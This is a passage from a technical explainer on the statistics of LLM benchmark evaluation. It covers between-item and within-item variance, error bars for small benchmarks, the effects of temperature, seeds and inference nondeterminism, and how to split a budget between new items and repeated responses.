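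With two responses per item, the second step gives half the disagreement rate, because each row with one correct and one incorrect response counts as 0.5 and every other row counts as 0.

The factor K/(K − 1) and the subtraction both correct for small K. Suppose an evaluator collects five responses per item from model B, and every item has a p_i of 0.6, so the true between-item variance is zero. The shares of correct responses will still differ between items by chance, with a variance of 0.24/5 = 0.048 on average. Without the subtraction, the evaluator would report this variance as a real difference in difficulty. The estimate of within-item variance would average 0.192 instead of 0.24 without the factor K/(K − 1).

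Adding items doesn't reduce this bias. The bias is the same in every row, so averaging over more rows only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Collecting more responses per item does reduce it, but few evaluators collect enough to ignore it.

Wang checked the effect on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics questions, using two models that had each answered every question about 1,000 times, which was enough to give nearly exact variances. Wang then drew five responses per question and estimated the between-item variance of the difference between the two models. Without the correction, the estimate had a relative error of about 70%, even when Wang resampled the questions to make a set of 2,000. The error was large because the two models found the same questions hard, so the true variance of the difference was small compared with the noise in the responses. For a single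 model, the bias is usually a smaller share of the total. For GPT-4.1 in the LeetCode data, it would add about 0.011 to 0.188.

After the subtraction, the estimated between-item variance can be slightly negative if the true value is close to zero. That did not happen for any of the 16 models Zhou and colleagues studied. They found that two or three responses per problem were enough for a rough estimate of how the variance splits.

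For the population error bar, the evaluator can take the standard deviation of the p̂_i and divide it by √n. This needs no correction, because the variance of the p̂_i already contains both the differences between items and the remaining noise in the responses, in the proportions the formula requires. A common mistake is to put the overall score into √(s(1 − s)/n), which is valid only if every item's result is 0 or 1. With ten responses per item in the example, that formula would give 3.6 points again and ignore the precision gained from the repeats.

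The variance of the p̂_i already includes response noise, so adding a separate term for it would count it twice. *L2-Bench* may do this, because it defines the between-task component as the variance of the observed task averages and then adds a within-task component. If so, its intervals are about 4–8% too wide, which is harmless. Zhou and colleagues knowingly accept a similar excess in one of their methods, a bootstrap that resamples the problems and then the responses to each. In their simulations, the double counting widened the intervals by less than 5%.

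These estimates assume that the responses to an item are independent once the item is fixed. If a provider returns a saved answer to a repeated prompt, the responses agree too often and the estimated within-item variance is too low. Noise in the scoring makes the estimate too high, because the calculation treats that noise as inconsistency in the model. For example, about 7% of the LeetCode attempts failed because they exceeded the time limit, and the same program can pass or fail depending on how busy the judging server is.

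### NIST's comparison of methods

NIST published its report on these questions, NIST AI 800-3, in February 2026. Keller and colleagues used data from 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, compares three ways of calculating an error bar on GPQA-Diamond.

The simplest method averages the results over the questions and divides their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. A second, "regression-free" method uses several trials per question and calculates the standard error for the chosen target, much as in the formulas above. The third fits a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

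| Target | Widest intervals | Middle | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Simple average | (GLMM not shown) | Regression-free |
| Population accuracy | Simple average | Regression-free | GLMM |

Every method gave similar accuracy estimates. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method. This is the third mistake described above, made larger by the lack of repeats. For population accuracy, the simple average is valid but less precise than the other methods. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in population accuracy. A statement that one model "significantly outperforms" another on GPQA-Diamond is therefore incomplete unless it specifies benchmark or population accuracy.

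NIST also used the mixed models to split the variance for individual tasks. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each question more consistently on Penguins than on Formal Fallacies, but their performance varied more from question to question. For a single model with the same score on both tasks, each of these differences implies the other, because the variance within questions and the variance between questions add up to μ(1 − μ), or about 0.14 at 83%.

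A user who gets a wrong answer to a Penguins question is less likely to benefit from asking again than one who gets a wrong answer on Formal Fallacies. The question format may be part of the reason. A model that is unsure whether an argument is valid can still guess correctly half of the time, so its answers to the same question can vary.

### What mixed models add and assume

A mixed model describes the chance of a correct answer with an equation. In a simple version for benchmarks, each language model has an ability, each item has a difficulty, and

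log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 when p is 0.5, about 1 when p is 0.73, and about 2 when p is 0.88. The software estimates each ability as a separate number, but it treats the difficulties as draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates that distribution's width. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, the abilities, with random ones, the difficulties. To get population accuracy, the software averages the chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties, including those of items that nobody has written.

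The regression-free method uses only one language model's marks at a time, while a mixed model can also use the marks of the other 21 to estimate how hard each item is. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the tested models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. An item with an unexpectedly high estimated difficulty may also have a wrong answer key.

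The extra precision depends on the equation being approximately right. The simple version above assumes that each item has the same difficulty for every language model and that these difficulties follow a bell curve. If a benchmark consists of very easy and very hard items with little in between, or if one developer's models are unusually good at chemistry, the intervals may be too narrow. NIST claims the advantage only for statistical models that are "well specified", and points out that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. A cautious evaluator could also report the regression-free interval and look for an explanation if the two differ much.

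Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a Bayesian version of this approach at the UK AI Security Institute. Their software arranges the data in levels, such as responses within items, items within subject areas, and subject areas within a language model's overall performance. It starts from a prior distribution, which represents how plausible each value was before the test, and updates it with the marks. Estimates at a lower level then move towards the average of the level above, which is called partial pooling. Small groups are affected the most because their own data provide the least information.

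The same idea applies to items. Suppose the p_i in the population follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, a and b. After c correct responses out of K, the best estimate of an item's p_i is (a + c)/(a + b + K). The table shows this estimate for three populations, the last of which uses the beta distribution that Zhou and colleagues fitted to GPT-4.1.

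| Population of per-prompt accuracies | Estimate after 4 correct out of 5 | Estimate after 5 correct out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all close to 0.6 (a = 60, b = 40) | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Mostly near 0 or 1 (a = 0.17, b = 0.11) | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Five correct answers out of five mean very little in the first population and a great deal in the last. Pooling lets the evaluator use the responses to all the other items when interpreting the few responses to each one, which considerably reduces the average error. But the evaluator needs repeated responses to each item to know which population applies. With one response per item, the evaluator can estimate only the average, a/(a + b), and any a and b with the right ratio fit equally well. If an analyst fits such a model to single responses anyway, the prior will determine the estimates for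 individual items.

Luettgau and colleagues' first example shows how little pooling can matter with plenty of data. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, with one response per item. They estimated its accuracy at 0.47 on coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 on reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). Multiplying the conventional standard errors by 1.96 gives almost the same intervals, about 0.44 to 0.50 and 0.83 to 0.85. They conclude that conventional standard errors are much narrower and could encourage overconfidence, but this compares a standard error with a 95% interval.

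A plain average over all 8,025 items gives an overall accuracy of about 0.78, because most of the items test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall accuracy midway between the coding and reasoning accuracies. Luettgau and colleagues regard the plain average as an overestimate, but whether it is one depends on the item population. It is too high if coding and reasoning matter equally to the user, and correct if the user's questions have the same mix as the test.

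Priors matter more when data are scarce. In this example, the prior puts the standard deviation between subject areas below 0.2 on the log-odds scale with about 95% probability, but the two areas differed by about 1.8. With more than a thousand items in each area, the data easily outweighed the prior. The prior would have pulled the estimate for an area with only 20 items strongly towards the others, even if the model was much worse in that area. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating the prior and checking what data it would predict before running the analysis.

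Their third example is GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They gave several models about ten attempts at each task, and on most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A model with each task's success rate drawn from a beta distribution fit these results substantially better than a binomial model without this variation between tasks. An evaluator who ignored the variation would underestimate how much the score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, much as they would by pooling the marks.

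### Small benchmarks

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent quantities approximately follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should replace it on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Such benchmarks are increasingly common because hard, specialised items are expensive to write.

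The usual interval fails most clearly at a perfect score. The AIME, a mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has 15 problems. If a model solves all 15, √(s(1 − s)/n) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which implies certainty that the model would never fail on a similar problem. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling 15 correct answers always produces 15 correct answers. At scores slightly below 100%, the interval can extend above 100%.

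Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for single responses. The classical Wilson interval stays between 0 and 1 and keeps a reasonable width when accuracy is near either limit. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally plausible. After S correct answers out of n, the accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 15 correct answers out of 15, both methods give an interval from about 80% to 100%.

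They tested the methods on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. The standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% at every size. The standard interval's 2.5-point shortfall at 100 items is small compared with the effect of pooling repeated marks, which reduced coverage to 60–72% in the LeetCode simulations. With 100 items, an evaluator who estimates the right quantity with the standard interval will usually do better than one who applies a Wilson interval to the wrong data.

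An evaluator can easily make both mistakes at once. If the evaluator collects ten responses to each of the 15 AIME problems and all 150 are correct, a Wilson interval for 150 out of 150 starts at 97.5%. That lower bound is far too high for population accuracy, because the evaluator has still seen only 15 problems. The simple Wilson and Bayesian formulas assume independent marks, so for estimating population accuracy they suit data with one response per item.

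Bowyer and colleagues designed a Bayesian model for groups of related questions, which an evaluator can adapt to repeated responses by treating each item as a group and its responses as the members. The model gives each group its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall accuracy, and estimates how widely the groups differ. In their simulations, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, but the test favoured it because the simulated data came from the same model and priors that the method assumes. When they ran tests with priors that didn't match the data, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

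## Zero temperature, fixed seeds and token probabilities

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero or fix the random seed to try to make a model give the same answer every time. With either setting, one response still cannot measure p_i, the probability that the model answers item i correctly under ordinary random sampling. For some short-answer items, an evaluator can read p_i directly from the model's token probabilities.

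### What temperature changes

Before randomly drawing each token at temperature T, the software raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. When the temperature is set to exactly zero, the software picks the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, this makes the output deterministic (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

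Per-prompt accuracy, p_i, depends on the settings, so it can differ between temperatures. If greedy decoding were deterministic, p_i would be 0 or 1 on every item, and one response would show which. One greedy response per item is therefore a sensible test of a product that will run at temperature zero, but it can be misleading as an estimate of accuracy at another temperature.

### What a greedy score estimates

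Suppose a model answers a true/false item with a single token and chooses the correct token with probability p_i at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, it gets the item right whenever p_i is above 0.5. Its average score under greedy decoding therefore estimates the share of items with p_i above 0.5, while μ is the average of p_i. Model B, with a p_i of 0.6 on every item, would score 100%, and a model with a p_i of 0.4 on every item would score zero. Greedy decoding would turn a 20-point difference between the models into a 100-point one.

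Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the temperature, and gives two examples with true/false items. At temperature 1, p_i is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 in the first example and from 1/3 to 1 in the second.

| Range of p_i at temperature 1 | Temperature used | Population accuracy | Between-item variance | Within-item variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
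| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

In the first example, greedy decoding removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance, and the total stays at 1/4. With one response per item, the error bar for population accuracy is therefore equally wide at both temperatures. The evaluator could narrow it by repeating the items at temperature 1, but not at temperature zero, where repeats would return the same marks.

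In the second example, greedy decoding also changes the accuracy. Values above 0.5 make up three-quarters of the range from 1/3 to 1, so the greedy score averages 3/4, although the model's accuracy at temperature 1 is 2/3. (Miller mistakenly gives the share as 1/4 at one point.) With 198 items, the standard error falls slightly, from 3.4 to 3.1 points, but the estimate is 8.3 points too high, and adding items would shrink the standard error without correcting this bias.

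With more than two options, a model can answer correctly under greedy decoding even when p_i is below 0.5. On a four-option item, a p_i of 0.3 is enough if the other 0.7 is split evenly among the three wrong options.

### Greedy decoding when the model reasons first

When a model works through several steps before answering, greedy decoding may not produce the model's most common answer. Suppose a model can start a problem with any of three methods. It picks the first 40% of the time and always gets 12, which is wrong. It picks each of the other two 30% of the time, and either one leads to the correct answer, 15, 90% of the time. Its p_i is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so 15 is its most likely answer. Greedy decoding gets 12 every time because it always picks the first method, which is the most likely of the three.

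Conversely, greedy decoding can find a correct answer that the model rarely reaches under sampling. So on reasoning tasks, a greedy score estimates neither μ nor the share of items with p_i above 0.5.

An evaluator who wants the model's most likely answer can collect many responses and take the most common one. This method, called majority voting, also measures something different from μ. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. Their average accuracies differ by one point, but both score 100% under majority voting with enough responses per question. Which measure is more useful depends on whether users will use a single response or a majority vote.

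### Greedy and sampled scores on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with random sampling on four open models from 2024. They used MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about stories). The models reasoned before answering. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Each cell below shows the greedy score followed by the sampled average, in percent.

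| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | IFEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 / 46.1 | 86.1 / 85.6 | 74.5 / 71.1 | 24.8 / 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.8 / 63.4 | 95.6 / 95.3 | 82.6 / 80.2 | 56.3 / 57.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 53.0 | 90.2 / 90.2 | 72.6 / 71.2 | 49.2 / 50.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 39.7 / 36.3 | 86.1 / 84.9 | 51.4 / 49.8 | 49.7 / 50.8 |

Many of the gaps are small, but their direction is consistent across models. All four models did at least as well with greedy decoding on the first three benchmarks and worse with it on MuSR. The article's text reports a gap of 3.4 points on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B, but its table lists that gap under IFEval and a gap of only 0.5 points under GSM8K.

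Some of the gaps between greedy and sampled scores are too large to be chance. If a greedy run were just another random run, its score for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR would differ from the sampled average with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but the actual difference was 4.2. The clearest case is Ministral on MMLU-Pro, where the gap was 3.4 points and the standard deviation would be only about 0.3, because the benchmark has more than 12,000 questions. The other three MuSR gaps, of 1.1 to 1.7 points, could each be chance.

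Zhang and colleagues also report the difference between the best and worst single sampled runs, which for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K was 18.6 points. They take this as evidence that one response per prompt is unreliable, but independent sampling can't explain such a large spread. From the published standard errors, a single run of the 1,319 GSM8K questions should have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The best and worst of 50 runs should then be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 3.1 points. Even if all the variance were within items, the expected spread would be only 4.4 points. The same calculation for the two largest benchmarks gives:

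| Model | GSM8K: expected spread | GSM8K: reported | MMLU-Pro: expected spread | MMLU-Pro: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 | 18.6 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The formula fits Qwen and Ministral almost exactly and fails badly for both Llama models. Something probably affected many items at once in some Llama runs, perhaps a fault in the software that extracts the answers, although the article doesn't discuss this. A single bad run out of 50 would barely change the averages. An evaluator with several runs can use the formula to check for faulty ones, because independent responses to more than a thousand questions should give nearly the same score each time.

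### Intermediate temperatures

Lowering the temperature, but not to zero, has a milder effect of the same kind. Wang measured the variance of the difference between two models' marks on CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about short programs. Most of this variance came from randomness in the responses at a temperature of 0.8, but from differences between questions at 0.2. The total variance was about the same at both.

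For a single model, the variance of one mark is μ(1 − μ), so temperature can change the total variance only by changing the average accuracy μ. The variance of the difference between two models also depends on how often both models fail on the same questions, so temperature can change it even if neither model's average accuracy changes. Wang found that the total variance still stayed close to its predicted value at low temperatures on various benchmarks, except when the models reasoned step by step.

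Sampling each prompt repeatedly would therefore remove much of the variance on CRUXEval at temperature 0.8, but little at 0.2. How much temperature shifts per-prompt accuracy also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 on GSM8K and MuSR, the per-prompt accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B moved away from 0 and 1, while those of the 70B model changed much less.

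### Why zero-temperature output still varies

Greedy decoding is rarely deterministic in practice. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then change too.

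The order of addition varies because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the routines on a graphics processor (GPU) split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can affect a user's answer.

Many researchers, including Yuan, Li and colleagues in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), had attributed the variation to parallel threads running in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that this explanation is incomplete. The same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on one GPU, but changing the batch size changed the result.

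The company then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a test with a smaller model, these routines increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds, even after some optimisation.

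Many responses can differ even when very few tokens change. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on GSM8K questions one at a time and then in batches of 32. The likeliest token changed at 197 of roughly 30,000 steps (about 0.65%), but because responses averaged 119 tokens, 53.8% of them differed somewhere. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also warn that a quick test can miss the problem. In a separate test, a Qwen model gave exactly the same results at every batch size with 512-token sequences, but not with 384-token sequences.

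Two responses can differ in wording and still get the same mark, so the effect on scores is usually smaller, but it can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. Independent random sampling on 30 problems gives a standard deviation of at most about 9.1 points, so greedy decoding made this score no more stable than random sampling would have. On MATH500, which has more problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

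Those results used a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the AIME scores were identical on all 12 systems, and only 2.2% of the MATH500 responses differed, compared with over 90% in the 16-bit format. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single greedy run, although it roughly doubles memory use and running time. For evaluators who can do several runs, they recommend random sampling instead.

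Other tests found much less variation. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs at temperature zero of a system built on GPT-4o-mini, on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The best and worst scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on each of 150 tool-calling tasks. The result varied between runs on only one, three and four tasks, respectively. A tool call is short, so it has few places where two tokens could be nearly tied, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

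The same audit tested harmless changes to the prompts, such as adding a label around the request, and concludes that they cause 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same prompt. That comparison is misleading because it compares the standard deviation of individual marks with that of a whole score, which averages 150 marks. In the audit's data, two versions of a prompt got different marks on 0.3% to 4.4% of attempts, while the reported correlations between reruns imply that two identical runs differed on about 0.1% to 1.2%. Rewording still had a clearly larger effect for two of the models, but for Llama 3.3 70B the two effects were about equal. A zero-temperature mark may apply only to one exact wording, even where reruns agree almost perfectly.

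Repeats at temperature zero also don't reveal p_i at ordinary temperatures. A model with a 0.7 chance of answering a one-token item correctly at temperature 1 would answer it correctly every time at temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out that the remaining variation comes from the few items on which the model gives two options nearly equal probability. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating such reruns as independent observations makes significance tests unreliable, because most of the extra scores are duplicates.

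### Models that don't accept a temperature of zero

With many recent models, evaluators can't choose greedy decoding. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, says that the available settings depend on the model, especially for newer reasoning models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes an error message for a requested temperature of 0.2, which says that the model supports only the default value of 1.

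Other services ignore the setting without returning an error. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, this happens with that model. An evaluator who requests a temperature of zero may therefore receive randomly sampled responses and report them as greedy. Some reasoning models reject the setting. *M-GATE* ran these at their default temperature and included them in its temperature-zero results, marked with an asterisk.

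### What a fixed seed does

A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of pseudorandom draws. If the model, prompt and computed probabilities are all the same, the same seed produces the same response. This is useful for finding bugs and checking someone else's run.

A fixed seed doesn't make the response more informative about p_i. With p_i = 0.7, about 70% of seeds lead to a correct response and 30% to an incorrect one, and the evaluator has seen the result of only one seed. Likewise, fixing the seed for a whole benchmark run reproduces the same score every time without bringing it any closer to the benchmark accuracy. The error bar should stay the same, because the choice of seed was still random.

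Wang notes that fixing the seed, unlike lowering the temperature, leaves the expected score unchanged, but works only for exactly the same model. After even a small update, the same random numbers may select different tokens, so the old and new models' scores don't share the same sampling noise. An evaluator who collects repeated responses to a prompt must also use a different seed for each one, or the responses will be identical.

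A seed controls only the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes control of these draws from numerical reproducibility, which requires routines that give the same result whatever else is in the batch.

### Reading p_i from the token probabilities

On some items, the evaluator can avoid sampling. Suppose a prompt makes the model answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter as its first token. If the correct letter is C and the model gives it a probability of 0.73, then p_i is 0.73. Miller recommends using this probability as the item's score instead of a 0 or 1.

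The within-item variance then disappears while the average stays the same, so one call per item gives the same precision as unlimited repeats. In Miller's first example, the variance of the score falls by two-thirds.

A token probability gives the per-prompt accuracy only if it equals the probability that the scorer would accept a response generated under the chosen settings. If the scorer accepts both "C" and "c", the evaluator must add their probabilities. If users will run the model at a temperature of 0.7, the evaluator must first adjust the probabilities to that temperature. Some evaluators consider only the four answer letters and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a different quantity whenever the model might begin with something else, such as "The".

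Rounding also affects token probabilities, so a measured probability is exact only for one computation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies nondeterminism through changes in token probabilities instead of changes in text. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% on one system and 46.64% on another, where "have" was slightly more likely at 46.65%. If "know" were the correct answer to an item, the score under greedy decoding would drop from 1 to 0, while the probability score would fall by about three percentage points.

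The method fails once the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the correct answer then depends on the reasoning that precedes it. To get p_i, the evaluator would have to multiply the probability of each possible line of reasoning by the chance of a correct answer after it, and add up the results. The geometry problem in the first section had only two lines of reasoning, with a 0.9 and a 0.2 chance of a correct answer, so the sum was easy to calculate and came to 0.69. A real model can produce far too many lines of reasoning to list.

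The answer's probability at the end of one response depends on the reasoning in that response. In the geometry example, it would be 0.9 or 0.2, never the overall p_i of 0.69. Averaging these probabilities over many responses would give p_i, but this is often only slightly better than averaging right-or-wrong marks, because a model has usually settled on an answer by the time it finishes reasoning, so the final probability is close to 0 or 1. The evaluator could instead tell the model to answer immediately, but this would measure its accuracy without reasoning, which may be much lower. For tasks that need reasoning, Miller recommends leaving the temperature unchanged and collecting several responses per item.

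## Why a fixed budget usually favours more items over more repeats

Every repeat uses a response that the evaluator could have collected on a new item. If new items cost nothing extra, using them instead of repeats gives a better estimate of population accuracy, however the model's per-prompt accuracies are spread. If items are expensive to write, some repetition is worthwhile, and a formula long used in household surveys gives the best number of repeats per item.

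### Dividing 1,000 responses

Suppose an evaluator can afford B responses and collects K of them for each of n items, so B = nK. The variance of the score is Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK). Replacing n with B/K gives

Var(score) = (K × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]) / B

The second term doesn't depend on how the evaluator splits the budget, because every response helps to average out the within-item variance. The first term grows with K, because asking each item K times leaves only B/K different items. So the variance is smallest at K = 1, whatever the distribution of p_i.

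The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 responses when the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example with 198 items.

| Items | Responses per item | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 | 750 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 | 429 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 250 |

With ten responses per item, the evaluator would need 400 items and 4,000 responses to match the precision of 1,000 items asked once.

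A response to a new item samples both the item population and the model's randomness, while a repeat samples only the randomness. How much new items help depends on how consistent the model is. Model A always solves 60% of items and never solves the rest, so repeats add no information. Asking it 100 items ten times each gives a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 items asked once. Model B has a p_i of 0.6 on every item, so a repeat is as good as a new item and every split of the 1,000 responses gives a standard error of 1.5 points. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of model they are testing therefore loses no precision by choosing K = 1.

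Miller calculates how much repeats reduce the variance when the number of items stays the same. With evenly spread p_i, two responses per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. Those designs require two, four and six times as many responses. Using the same number of responses on new items would cut the variance by a half, three-quarters and five-sixths. Miller advises raising K until the remaining response noise is small compared with the between-item variance. An evaluator can use this advice to decide when to stop adding repeats, but not to judge whether repeats were the best use of the response budget.

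The derivation assumes a single model and a large supply of items drawn independently from the population. Related items add less information than independent ones, and the best split between items and repeats can change when the item pool is small and fixed or when two models are compared on the same items.

### Effective sample size

The last column of the table is the effective sample size, the number of independent single responses that would give the same standard error. Its formula is

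effective sample size = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the between-item share of a single mark's variance. In the example ρ is 1/3, so 100 items asked ten times are worth 1,000/(1 + 9/3) = 250 responses. As K grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ. However often the evaluator repeats those 100 items, the marks can never be worth more than 300 independent responses.

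Repeats can help much less on real benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744 on LeetCode problems, with values for individual models ranging from 0.59 to 0.95. At the median, asking 100 problems ten times each gives about as much information as 130 independent responses, and unlimited repeats would raise this only to 134.

Zhou and colleagues express the same limit as a "variance ceiling" of 1/ρ, the largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance of a score. The median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited repeats on their 99 problems would have given the same precision as one response to each of about 133 problems. The confidence interval would have narrowed by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the lowest ρ.

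A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would lower ρ and make repeats more useful. But even at a ρ of 0.1, ten responses to each of 100 items would give only as much precision as 526 independent responses.

### When items cost money

Someone has to write each item, check its answer and make sure that models haven't already seen it in their training data. Suppose an item costs c_item to make and each response costs c_resp, including the cost of marking it. Then n items with K responses each cost n(c_item + K × c_resp). With a total budget of C, the variance of the score is

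(c_item + K × c_resp) × (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on K. The term K × c_resp × Var(p) rises with K, because money spent on repeats can't buy items. The term c_item × E[p(1 − p)]/K falls, because repeats get more information out of each item already paid for. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

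K = √( (c_item / c_resp) × (E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)) )

Repeats are therefore worth more when items are expensive, when responses are cheap, and when the model answers the same item inconsistently. If items are free, the formula gives K = 0, so the evaluator collects the minimum of one response per item.

Suppose an item costs $50 and a model's p_i are evenly spread, so that the within-item variance is twice the between-item variance. If a response costs $0.50, the best K is √(100 × 2), or about 14. If a response costs $5, as it might in a long agent task, the best K is √(10 × 2), or about 4.5. The table shows what a $10,000 budget buys in each case, with standard errors in percentage points.

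| Responses per item | Items (responses at $0.50) | Standard error | Items (responses at $5) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 3.6 | 181 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 190 | 2.5 | 133 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 175 | 2.3 | 83 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 133 | 2.6 | 33 | 5.1 |

When responses cost $0.50 each, collecting only one per item is a poor choice, because four more add only $2 to an item that already costs $50. Any K from 5 to 50 responses per item then gives a standard error within about 10% of the best. When responses cost $5 each, too many repeats raise the standard error substantially, because 50 responses cost five times as much as the item and leave less money for new items.

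More consistent models need fewer repeats. In the LeetCode data, the within-item variance was about 0.28 times the between-item variance, so the best K for a $50 problem is about 5 with $0.50 responses and about 2 with $5 responses. Zhou and colleagues calculate that their choice of five responses would be best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a response. Compared with the best K, using five would widen the interval by only 1.3% if problems cost ten times that much, and by 9% if they cost a tenth as much.

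Zhou and colleagues also conclude that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. Above that ratio, the formula gives a K greater than 1, but the number of responses per item must be a whole number. K + 1 responses are better than K only if the quantity under the square root is greater than K(K + 1), so two are better than one only if it is greater than 2. For the LeetCode data, a problem would have to cost more than about seven times as much as a response.

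The cost of an item per model also depends on how many models it will test. If M models take the same benchmark, the writing cost per model is c_item/M, and the best K falls by a factor of √M. With 25 models, a $50 item costs $2 per model. The best K in the example then drops from 14 to about 3 with $0.50 responses, and from 4 or 5 to 1 with $5 responses. A company that writes a private test for one product should therefore repeat its items more than the maintainers of a public leaderboard. If a benchmark's answers leak into training data after a few months, the writing cost is spread over fewer models, which makes repetition more attractive.

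An evaluator who downloads an existing benchmark gets the items for free but has a limited number of them. They should get a response to every item before repeating any.

### The same formula in household surveys

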